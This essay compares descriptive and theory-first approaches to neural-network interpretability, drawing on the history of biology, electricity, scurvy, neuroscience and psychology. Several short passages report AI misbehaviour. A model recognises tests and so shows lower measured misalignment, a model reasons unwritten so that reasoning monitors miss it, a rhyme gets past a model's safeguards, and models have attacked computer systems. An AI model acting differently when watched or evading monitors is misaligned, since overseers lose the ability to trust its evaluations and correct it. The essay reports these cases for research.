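# Describing neural networks case by case or building a theory of them first

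## Describing a neural network and explaining it by theory

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network and how it produces the network's behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it does well on examples, so researchers can build a network without knowing how it works. They disagree about how to study it. Some take a descriptive approach, in which they examine, record and classify phenomena case by case before looking for general laws, much as naturalists did with plants and animals. Others take a theory-first approach, in which they start from general principles, derive what a network should contain or do, and test those predictions.

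### What a trained network is

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights, which stay the same for every input after training. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

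Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after a given layer as a sum:

stream = initial token numbers + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The attention part of a layer has several units called heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms the information at each position, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by "neurons". Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component contributed.

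Training starts from random weights and repeats one small correction a great many times:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L is the network's error on its training data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. People choose the architecture, the data, the measure of error and the rule, but not the weights that training produces.

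Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every number in it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say the obstacle to understanding is "not opacity, but complexity". Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which contains every machine instruction but doesn't explain their purpose. A network may be even harder to understand, because even a large weight can have no function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, discuss connections between components that are never active on the same text. Such connections may be by-products of squeezing many components through a small space, and a reader who assumed each one had a function would misunderstand the network.

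Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science" because it studies a mathematical object by experiment. Natural sciences use experiments to explain physical phenomena, while formal sciences, such as algebra, deduce theorems about abstract systems. A trained network is a mathematical function that people made, so it seems suited to formal science, but interpretability researchers seldom prove theorems about it. They observe it, make conjectures and try to refute them. Their measurements are exact, their experiments repeat perfectly, and they can intervene anywhere in the system. They already have the formalism that a physicist usually has to look for, and they experiment on it to understand it.

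Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the gaps in our understanding of neural networks using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out the algorithm. They hold that people know essentially everything at the third level, implementation, and little at the other two. They conclude that researchers must work as naturalists facing a complex system.

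Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory because of the same facts. They reason that if the equations of training are explicit and every quantity is measurable, predictions are unusually easy to test. I think access alone doesn't favor either theory or case-by-case description, since easy experiments help someone testing a prediction as much as someone who is just looking.

### Features, circuits and interventions

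Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, but many neurons responded to several. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most researchers have moved on to studying a different unit, the feature.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Networks usually represent a feature as a direction in their activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. Researchers measure how strongly the pattern is present by projecting the activations onto it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that people use "feature" both for the thing in the world (the bridge) and for the pattern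 in the network that stands for it. What a model represents is a separate question from where and in what form it represents it. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping their directions.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. In the induction circuit, for example, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text, the model will predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which is consistent with a two-step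 computation.

Researchers test such accounts in several ways:

- A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from activations. A linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations for its name.
- Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its output to zero. If the account of the induction circuit is right, a model without the second head should get worse at continuing repeated names.
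- Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change behaviour. Researchers have found a direction that makes a chat model refuse more requests when they add it and fewer when they subtract it.

A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation and steering provide evidence about use, but they can also mislead. When one component is removed, others sometimes compensate for it, and Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal may not be the model's entire representation of refusal.

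### Four kinds of result

The months of the year illustrate almost every kind of result that a study of a network can produce. The simplest kind is a single observation, such as that the twelve months lie in a circle, in calendar order, in the activations of several language models.

With enough observations, researchers can begin to classify them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) sort the known shapes by the kind of concept represented. Cyclic concepts such as months and weekdays form circles. Open-ended sequences such as historical years form curved lines with ripples. For places and dates, a probe can read the coordinates from the model's representations.

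A quantitative regularity states how one measured quantity depends on another. Karkada and colleagues found that in ordinary text, how often two months occur near each other, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them. January and March are therefore as strongly associated as June and August, and the association falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Networks themselves also show such regularities. The most famous are scaling laws, by which a model's error falls as a power of its size, its data and the computation used in training. Nobody can yet derive the exponents of those laws reliably for realistic models, so a regularity can be exact and useful before anyone can explain it.

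For the months there is an explanation, in the sense of an argument from which the circle follows. Karkada and colleagues work with word embedding models, simple networks that give each word one list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. Earlier work had shown that such a model learns the leading eigenvectors of a table of word associations, that is, the table's dominant patterns of variation. If association depends only on the interval, then in the twelve-by-twelve table for the months each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Each month therefore gets the coordinates

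(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

where x is the month's place in the year on a scale from −1 to 1. The first pair of coordinates traces the circle, and the later pairs add ripples. For an exponential fall-off with range σ, and in the limit of many evenly spaced words, the sizes are

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

so the ripples shrink as n grows. The predicted shapes match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also the activations of large language models, although the proof covers only the embeddings.

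Karkada and colleagues found that the circle survived even after they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this apparent refutation to the many other words that also vary with the time of year and carry the pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) has since extended the argument to other symmetries and derived a sphere that other researchers had found in language models' representations of celestial objects.

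The observation underlying this work was less secure than it looked, because researchers had drawn a smooth ring through only a handful of points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used the seven days of the week to test whether positions between the points mean anything. If they do, late on Monday should lie part of the way towards Tuesday. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure, while steering in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. This is compatible with the derivation, which covers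 only where the words lie, not the space between them, but anyone who steered along the ring to change the time of day would have been misled.

The descriptive approach starts with observations and works towards general principles, while the theory-first approach starts with principles and uses them to predict observations that nobody has made yet. Both approaches are old. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert took the theoretical approach in 1969, when they proved that certain simple networks could not represent particular functions. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus took the descriptive approach in 2014, when they examined the layers of an image classifier and reported edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the later ones.

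"Explanation" also has a weaker sense, which doesn't require deriving anything from a general law. A tested account of the induction circuit describes what causes what in a given model, and most people would call that an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate what a law adds with two examples from philosophy. It is a law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. It may be just as true that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, but we can't infer anything about the next member from that.

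### Three questions in one debate

People who argue about description and theory are often answering different questions. One question is which should come first. Description came first in the case of the months, where theorists had a circle to derive because others had already found one. Simon and colleagues say it also came first for induction heads and for the sine and cosine patterns that networks learn when they do arithmetic.

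Even if description has to come first in each case, how a field should divide its effort at any one time is a separate question. A field with hundreds of unexplained observations might gain more from one extra theorist than from one extra observer, while a field with elegant theories of toy networks might gain more from the observer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect several standards for a successful explanation from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, appeal to general laws, and usefulness on some further task. Another is unification, which they define as how much better an explanation predicts many observations jointly than one at a time. These standards can rank the same two pieces of work differently. The lack of an agreed ranking already causes trouble. They cite a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave incompatible accounts of the same model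 that both looked valid.

Much of the disagreement is about this last question. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, want researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. A commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is true, but the commenter chose two successes and left out the open-ended programmes that failed. A reader made the opposite complaint about *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay expressing hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. The reader objected that a one-sentence rhyme can be enough to get past a model's safeguards, and that a law about averages over millions of weights would miss that event. Such a law could succeed as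 science without answering this objection.

### Ambitious and pragmatic work

Interpretability research also divides by goal. Ambitious interpretability aims for a full and faithful account of how a network works, while pragmatic interpretability uses whatever partial understanding is enough to solve a chosen safety problem. Some researchers pursue each goal by describing networks, and others by building theory.

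In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, publish an atlas of single neurons with a short description of each. Cammarata, a co-author, hopes to make whole networks legible this way. Description can also solve a specific practical problem. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers had no general theory of how models recognise tests, but they could still find a direction for that recognition, subtract it, and measure a rate of about 8%.

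Simon and colleagues want a single mathematical theory of training, internal representations and final weights, which they call learning mechanics. Its scope is ambitious, though it would deliberately leave out fine detail. The best example of theory's practical use comes from engineering. Theorists worked out how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider so that training stays stable and the network still learns features. Engineers can therefore find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This reduces cost but does not address safety, and Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully account for how well the method works at realistic widths.

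How ambitious research is and whether it describes networks or explains them by theory are separate questions, and confusing them can lead to misreading the evidence. A laboratory that gives up on complete reverse-engineering, as Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind did, has become less ambitious, but that does not mean it has turned from description to theory. Its disappointment with one ambitious programme of description is not evidence that theory would have done better.

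### What alignment needs, and when

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, needs interpretability to do what behavioural tests cannot. According to Barez and colleagues, this includes finding intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving assurances about situations that nobody has tested. The need is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may catch less. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, describes how AI systems are doing more of the work of building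 their successors, which leaves less time to study each model before it is replaced. Simon and colleagues remark that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, but Lindsey's team now favours research that can help within 18 months.

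## Description before theory in biology, electricity and medicine

People who want to describe neural networks before explaining them often appeal to older sciences. Chris Olah, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), compares himself and his colleagues to the first anatomists, who found rich structure in the body but had no organising principles for it yet. Elsie Jang, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, points out that people had steam engines before thermodynamics and vaccines before germ theory. Her examples show that practical skill can come before theory, which is slightly different from showing that description can, since a good engineer may never have catalogued anything. Biology, electricity and medicine are better tests, because historians know in some detail what the early observers believed when they started and how long it took to explain their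 observations.

### Linnaeus, Darwin and the notebooks

Biology looks like the best case for collecting observations before building a theory. The Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus published his classification of nature, *Systema Naturae*, in 1735. He sorted flowering plants mainly by the number and arrangement of their stamens and pistils, the male and female parts, which anyone could count. Linnaeus knew that this rule was artificial and hoped for a more natural arrangement later. He and the naturalists after him found that species fall into groups within groups, with species in genera, genera in orders and orders in classes. Charles Darwin explained this pattern in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 124 years after Linnaeus's catalogue. Species with a recent common ancestor make up a small group, and small groups with an older common ancestor make up a larger one.

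Darwin said that he had worked in the same order. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), which he wrote in 1876, he recalled that he opened his first notebook on species in July 1837 and collected facts on a large scale without any theory. That is hard to reconcile with the notebook itself, in which he already assumed that species change into other species and drew a small branching tree of descent beneath the words "I think". By the end of 1838 he also had the idea of natural selection. He did collect before he theorised, on the voyage of the *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836, but the two decades of collecting he did for the *Origin* came after the theory, and he used what he collected to test it and fill it out.

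Friedrich Steinle, a historian of science, explains in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) that scientists' published accounts usually present results from the viewpoint they reached at the end, often with concepts they lacked at the start. Historians therefore have reason to put more trust in working notes that nobody meant to publish, which reveal more of what the scientists did.

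Darwin also gave a different account of his method when the *Origin* was under attack. In *To Henry Fawcett*, a letter of September 1861, he thanked the economist, who had just defended the book at a scientific meeting in Manchester. A critic there had apparently regretted that Darwin did not publish his facts alone. Darwin recalled an old view that geologists should only observe, and remarked that on that principle a man might as well count the pebbles in a gravel pit and describe their colours. He thought observation had to be "for or against some view" to be useful. The letter's editors mention a supporting case, that of Hermann Trautschold in Moscow. He had known for several years about fossils intermediate between species in the nearby Jurassic rocks, but set no value on the specimens until he read a German translation of the *Origin*. He then published a description of them.

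Darwin's work on barnacles, from 1846 to 1854, is a good example of description guided by a question. He published several volumes on their anatomy and classification. Most barnacles are hermaphrodites, with male and female organs in one body. Darwin found some species in which tiny males, little more than reproductive organs, lived attached to females, and related species in which similar males lived attached to hermaphrodites. A naturalist could easily have taken the males for parasites. Darwin told his friend Joseph Hooker in 1848 that he would never have worked out what they were if his theory had not convinced him that separate sexes must have evolved from hermaphrodites by small steps. The volumes do not argue for evolution, so naturalists who would have rejected it could still use them. The Royal Society gave Darwin a medal in 1853, partly for this work.

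### Macleay's circles of five

A theory can also mislead a collector. Between 1819 and 1821 the English entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed the quinarian system, in which every natural group of animals contains exactly five smaller groups. These five form a circle, each most resembling its neighbours, and each divides into five in the same way. Macleay also expected groups in matching positions on different circles to resemble each other, though more superficially. In the 1820s and 1830s William Swainson and others applied the system to birds and much of the rest of the animal kingdom.

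Macleay's idea had some merit. He had separated close affinity from mere analogy, which naturalists often confused, and his circles implied predictions. If a circle had only four known members, somebody should eventually find a fifth. But quinarians protected the number five from contrary evidence. When they had four groups, they left a gap for an undiscovered one, and when they had six, they could merge two.

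Hugh Strickland objected in 1840 that nobody had grounds for fixing the shape of the natural system in advance. He proposed to start from one species, place its closest relatives around it at distances that reflected their resemblance, and continue outwards. When he charted the kingfishers, he got irregular branches instead of the circles of five that the quinarian system predicted. Most naturalists dropped that system during the 1840s. The theory of common descent later removed any reason to expect such a pattern, because nothing keeps the number of groups fixed as lineages split and die out.

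Macleay and Darwin both classified animals with a theory in mind. Darwin could say what would disprove his theory, such as a complex organ that could not have formed by small steps, while Macleay and the other quinarians could always regroup the animals they had examined to fit theirs. Researchers who derive what a neural network should contain also risk making any result fit their theory if they decide how to group the network's activations only after seeing them.

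### Kuhn on facts without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn gave the classic reason for doubting that a science can get very far by collecting facts alone. A paradigm, in his sense, is an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for further research, as physicists accepted Newton's *Opticks* in the eighteenth century. Without a paradigm or a candidate for one, he argues, all the facts that might bear on a subject are likely to seem "equally relevant", so people gather whatever is readily available and produce a "morass". His example is the natural histories that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century. The history of heat lists the warming that occurs when substances mix, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated to fit into any theory.

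Collectors also leave things out, because no description is complete. Early writers on electricity knew that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost none mentioned that the chaff then bounces off, because bouncing seemed mechanical and not electrical.

In Kuhn's account, electrical research became more productive once experimenters had a theory to narrow what they studied. Some of them thought that electricity was a fluid, so they tried to bottle it. In the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that a casual observer might never have discovered. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then persuaded most electrical researchers to accept his theory, even though it could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

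Kuhn allows a few exceptions, such as ancient statics and geometrical optics, where loosely gathered facts were clear enough to produce a first paradigm. He also says that collectors need some belief about what matters, and if their facts don't supply one, it comes from philosophy, another science or accident. Interpretability may have borrowed its beliefs from another science. Its researchers disagree about whether the field has a paradigm, and Jang reports that one of them, Lee Sharkey, thinks it inherited one from computational neuroscience.

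### Experimenting without a theory

In *Entering New Fields* (1997), Steinle describes exploratory experimentation, which he places in the wide range between testing a theory and fumbling with apparatus. Scientists practise it when they have no theory of a subject and perhaps not even suitable concepts for it. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, sums up the procedure in four parts. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically and look for regularities of the form "if this, then that". If they can't state any in the existing terms, they revise the terms. Finally, they try to build a simple arrangement that displays the regularity clearly.

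Charles Dufay, a chemist who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, worked in this way in 1733. For more than a century, people had kept lists of materials that attract light objects after rubbing and materials that do not. Some had noticed that materials attract better when they are warm and dry. Dufay took every material he could get and made it as warm and dry as he could. One substance after another moved from the second list to the first, until he could state that everything one can rub becomes electric, except metals.

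He then turned to repulsion, which some earlier experimenters had reported and others had denied. He made the effect reproducible and rearranged the surroundings to rule out the suggestion that something nearby was pulling the object away. He could keep a piece of gold leaf floating above a charged glass tube. He then varied how he charged the bodies, how strongly he charged them, their size and material, and the distance between them. The results confused him. He found only one rule, and it applied only when one body had charged the other. A charged body attracts an uncharged one until it passes on some of its charge, and then repels it.

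Dufay made his breakthrough when he brought another charged object near the floating leaf. Charged glass repelled the leaf, but charged copal, a resin, attracted it. He wrote that this disconcerted him enormously. He tested more materials, found that they fell into two classes, and proposed two kinds of electricity, which he named after glass and resin. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. His earlier rule was a special case, since a body that gets its charge from another gets the same kind.

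Dufay knew the theories of his day about streams of invisible electrical matter but avoided them. By 1739 an influential textbook presented the two kinds of electricity as a fact of experience. When Franklin later proposed a single fluid, with "positive" for an excess and "negative" for a shortage, he and his opponents argued about the fluids but not about the regularity Dufay had found.

This is a fair answer to Kuhn. Dufay's rule covers Kuhn's example of what collectors miss, the chaff that bounces off the glass, and Dufay found the rule without a theory of what electricity is. He did have a question, a rough idea of which phenomena were electrical and a hint about warmth and dryness. But he wrongly thought that the kind of electricity depended only on the material. In the 1750s John Canton showed that roughened glass takes either kind, depending on what one rubs it with. A regularity may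 fail when someone changes a condition that its discoverer kept fixed.

Researchers who explore the same phenomenon can also arrive at different concepts. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current affects a compass needle. Other researchers could easily repeat the experiment but struggled to describe it, because the needle's movement at first seemed to be neither attraction nor repulsion. Some needed half a page to say where the battery, the wire and the compass were. That autumn in Paris, André-Marie Ampère laid the basis for a theory of forces between small elements of current. Michael Faraday took up the subject in London a year later and came to think in terms of lines of force in the space around wires and magnets.

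Steinle stresses that the two schemes were incompatible, although both men were responding to the same discovery and knew something of each other's work. Few physicists understood Faraday's concepts until James Clerk Maxwell began to express them mathematically in the late 1850s. On a smaller scale, interpretability researchers also gave two incompatible accounts of the same model.

Elliott's own example is closer to safety work. Manufacturers were putting nanoparticles into sunscreens and clothing before toxicologists knew which properties made the particles harmful. In 2005 a working group led by Gunter Oberdörster proposed measuring about fifteen properties, including size, shape, surface charge and time in storage, and testing the particles on many kinds of tissue. Toxicologists normally expect harm to rise with the mass of a dose. With nanoparticles, they found that a smaller mass could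 do as much harm or more if its total surface area was larger. Regulators can act on that finding without knowing how the particles cause harm.

### Scurvy and the cost of not knowing why

Scurvy is a better test of timeliness because lives depended on the answer. The disease, caused by a lack of vitamin C, rots the gums, exhausts the patient and eventually kills. Lloyd (1963), in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, reports that 1,051 of the 1,955 men on George Anson's voyage round the world, which began in 1740, died on the way, nearly all from scurvy.

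In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, took twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them the same quarters and basic diet, and divided them into six pairs. *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?* (Milne, 2012) lists the pairs' daily treatments as cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and other ingredients, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men who ate it was fit for duty, and the other recovered well enough to nurse the rest. Some historians suspect Lind of inventing the trial, since his patients do not appear on the ship's sick list. A surgeon of the East India Company had already recommended lemon juice for scurvy in 1617.

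Lind gave no reason for choosing these six treatments, and he was lucky. Hughes, in *James Lind and the cure of scurvy* (1975), imagines that Lind had instead taken six remedies from a popular manual of 1745, which included nettle juice, cress and oranges. All six pairs would almost certainly have recovered, and Lind would have learned very little.

The Royal Navy approved a general issue of lemon juice in 1795, 42 years after Lind published his results. Tröhler, in an essay for the James Lind Library (2003), is more forgiving of the delay than the many writers who have blamed it on official stupidity. The Navy's medical board had many proposed cures to choose from, and Lind did not press his own. He thought scurvy was a disease of digestion with several causes. He gave the trial four pages in a book of about 450 and, according to Milne, nowhere stated clearly that citrus juice is a cure.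 He recommended heating the juice down to a concentrate so that it would keep at sea, but this destroyed much of the vitamin C, so later observers saw no benefit.

The belief that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction made malt seem a more plausible remedy. Malt was cheap and easy to store, but it contained almost no vitamin C. James Cook kept his crews unusually healthy, largely by finding them fresh vegetables, yet he later recommended malt.

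Statistics helped persuade officials that lemon juice prevented scurvy. Naval surgeons had begun to keep records for whole fleets, and in 1793 a fleet with plenty of lemon juice, preserved in alcohol, reached Madras after nineteen weeks without scurvy and without calling at a port. A history quoted by the blog Idle Words (2010) gives 1,457 scurvy admissions to the naval hospital at Haslar in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810. Lloyd says that a single cruise in 1780 landed 2,400 cases there, so the starting figure is uncertain, but the fall was very large on either count.

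Nobody knew why lemon juice cured scurvy, and the natural guess was the acid. Thomas Trotter, who had helped persuade the Admiralty to issue the juice, reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as the freshest fruit. Citric acid is not vitamin C and does not cure scurvy, so something else must have helped his patients, perhaps fresh food.

Anyone who thought the acid prevented scurvy had no reason to prefer lemons to limes, which are just as sour. In the second half of the nineteenth century the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Lloyd suggests this was partly because limes were cheaper. People had long called both juices "lime juice", which made the change easy to overlook. Steamships had also shortened voyages, so fewer crews went without fresh food for long enough to fall ill.

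*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), by Chick, Hume and colleagues, compares two Arctic expeditions. The crew of the *Investigator*, which carried lemon juice in 1850, stayed remarkably free of scurvy through two years of hardship. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which carried lime juice in 1875, suffered badly from scurvy by the end of their first winter.

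Some doctors responded by doubting that fruit and vegetables helped at all. Lloyd recounts that a paper presented to the Royal Society around 1900 denied that either lime juice or fresh vegetables could prevent or cure scurvy, and blamed tainted food. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, adds that others blamed damp, dirt or acid in the blood. Most people had accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but a few rejected it until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

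Progress on scurvy resumed in 1907, when the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich produced the disease in guinea pigs by restricting their diet. This let researchers compare foods by testing them on animals. Fourteen years before anyone isolated vitamin C, Chick and colleagues found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

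The Navy was right to act in 1795, since a full explanation was more than a century away. When it later switched to limes, it should have tested whether they still worked, which would have been much easier than developing a theory. A trial like Lind's, with lemons for some patients and limes for others, would probably have been enough.

### How far the cases apply to networks

Darwin depended on collectors and museums for his specimens, and Lind had only two men for each treatment. A researcher who has a network's weights faces neither limit, and Olah lists access to all the weights as one of interpretability's advantages over neuroscience. The intervals in these histories, such as the 124 years between Linnaeus and Darwin, are therefore a poor guide to how long researchers will need to catalogue networks.

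Complete access does not solve Kuhn's problem and may make it worse, because someone who can record everything still has to decide what to look at. In *Neural networks and the human body*, Thomas Dooms blames the false theories of early medicine partly on a lack of tools, and sees no excuse for sloppy work in a field where researchers can inspect and control everything they study. But the Navy could have discovered with its existing tools that limes were weaker than lemons against scurvy, if someone had asked.

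Dufay's procedure applies to networks more directly than any of the dates, because networks are easy to vary systematically. One such experiment tested whether clock times move a weekday along its ring.

We can't estimate from history how often either approach succeeds, because the famous cases come mostly from sciences that succeeded, and few people remember the catalogues that led nowhere. Networks also change, unlike lemons or glass. Vitamin C prevented scurvy in 1932 just as it had in 1747, but developers replace a language model within months, and only tests on the new model can establish whether a finding about the old one still holds. A safety team that steers a model with a direction it can't explain is in the same position as the Navy in 1795, which issued lemon juice without knowing why it prevented scurvy. The team has good reason to use what works, provided that it repeats the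 test each time the model changes.

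## Facts without a theory in brain science and psychology

Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their methods from brain science. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey traces the habit of collecting the inputs that most excite a neuron to the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. He also compares ablation in networks with burning or cooling part of a brain. Brain scientists and psychologists have used such methods for much longer, and by the 1970s some were complaining that their findings did not add up to an explanation.

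### Single neurons and Marr's objection

In the late 1950s Hubel and Wiesel lowered fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and projected spots of light onto a screen. One neuron did not respond to the spots but fired vigorously when they slid a glass slide into the projector and its edge cast a faint line across the screen. They found that many neurons there respond to a line or edge at a particular angle. They called a neuron simple if it responded only to a line in an exact place, and complex if the line could be anywhere in a small region. They suggested that a simple cell could work by adding up signals from a row of cells that each respond to a round spot.

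Other researchers found neurons in monkeys that respond to hands, neurons in rats that fire when the animal is in a certain place and, in 2005, a neuron in a human patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

David Marr held in *Vision* (1982) that no catalogue of what individual neurons respond to could explain seeing. Finding the legendary grandmother cell, which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how the brain constructs it from simpler cells. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) repeats his advice to start with aerodynamics.

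Marr illustrated his three levels of analysis with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. Addition is the right operation because its rules match what shoppers expect from a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price.

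At the algorithmic level, the steps depend on how the register represents numbers. To add 89 and 12 in decimal, it adds 9 and 2, writes 1, carries 1 and ends with 101. In binary the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101, and the carries occur in different places. At the implementation level, the register might be built from toothed wheels or transistors. Someone who recorded every transistor during this sum could list which ones switch on for which digits and still not realise that the machine was adding.

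Marr then tried to say what Hubel and Wiesel's cells were for. At an edge, the brightness of an image changes fastest, so its second derivative passes through zero. If I is the image and G is a bell-shaped filter that blurs it slightly to suppress noise, edges lie where

∇²(G ∗ I) = 0

Cells that are excited by light at the centre of a small round area and inhibited by light around it roughly compute the left-hand side of the equation. Marr proposed that simple cells detect short, straight runs of zeros.

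Most vision scientists now describe simple cells as filters instead. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural photographs with as few active units as possible, and its units came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as simple cells do. Marr was right that the catalogue gave no reason for the cells, but his own explanation was probably wrong. Olshausen and Field could tell that their explanation was promising because Hubel and Wiesel had already described the cells that a successful theory should produce.

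### Newell's twenty questions

Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also studied human thought, had a similar worry about psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), he commented on the papers at a symposium of leading experimental psychologists. He admired each paper but could not see how they would ever form a whole.

In a few minutes Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, each with at least one follow-up study. They included the moon looking larger near the horizon and people tending to remember the end of a list best. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Psychologists would discover a phenomenon, run many experiments on it and use the results to argue for one side of such a question. Newell thought that these questions only got muddier, whereas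 each answer in the game of twenty questions narrows the possibilities.

Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, *Science* published a new explanation, based on how quickly memories fade. Newell was confident it would not settle the matter.

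He blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task by different methods. An average over several methods can show a regularity that none of them has. When David Klahr timed people judging how many items were in front of them, each extra item at first seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When he looked at a single subject and left out the trials with eye movements, the figure fell to 25. Theorists also rarely specified what Newell called the control structure, the rules that determine which mental operation comes next. Unless they specified it, they could always think of another method that would fit the result.

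Newell also objected that psychologists took only a conclusion from earlier work, such as "one memory" or "two memories", so nobody had to reconcile a new explanation with all the old data.

He proposed three remedies:

- Build complete models that can actually carry out the experimental task.
- Study one complex task, such as chess, so thoroughly that all the results have to fit together.
- Build a single program that performs many different small tasks.

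Newell partly illustrated the second with Donald Dansereau's work on mental arithmetic, such as 17 × 638. Dansereau measured the time for each step in separate small experiments, then used those times to predict how long the whole calculation would take. He could not adjust the times afterwards to make the prediction fit.

Newell wanted psychologists to keep finding phenomena, and he hoped his list would double in ten years. At the end of his paper, he wondered whether they would have found the essential structure of the mind by 1992, the retirement date he had picked for the argument. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he pursued the third remedy himself. He developed SOAR, a general problem-solving program that he presented as a unified theory of cognition. He worked on it until he died in 1992, while most psychologists went on studying separate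 phenomena.

### Tinbergen and the case for watching first

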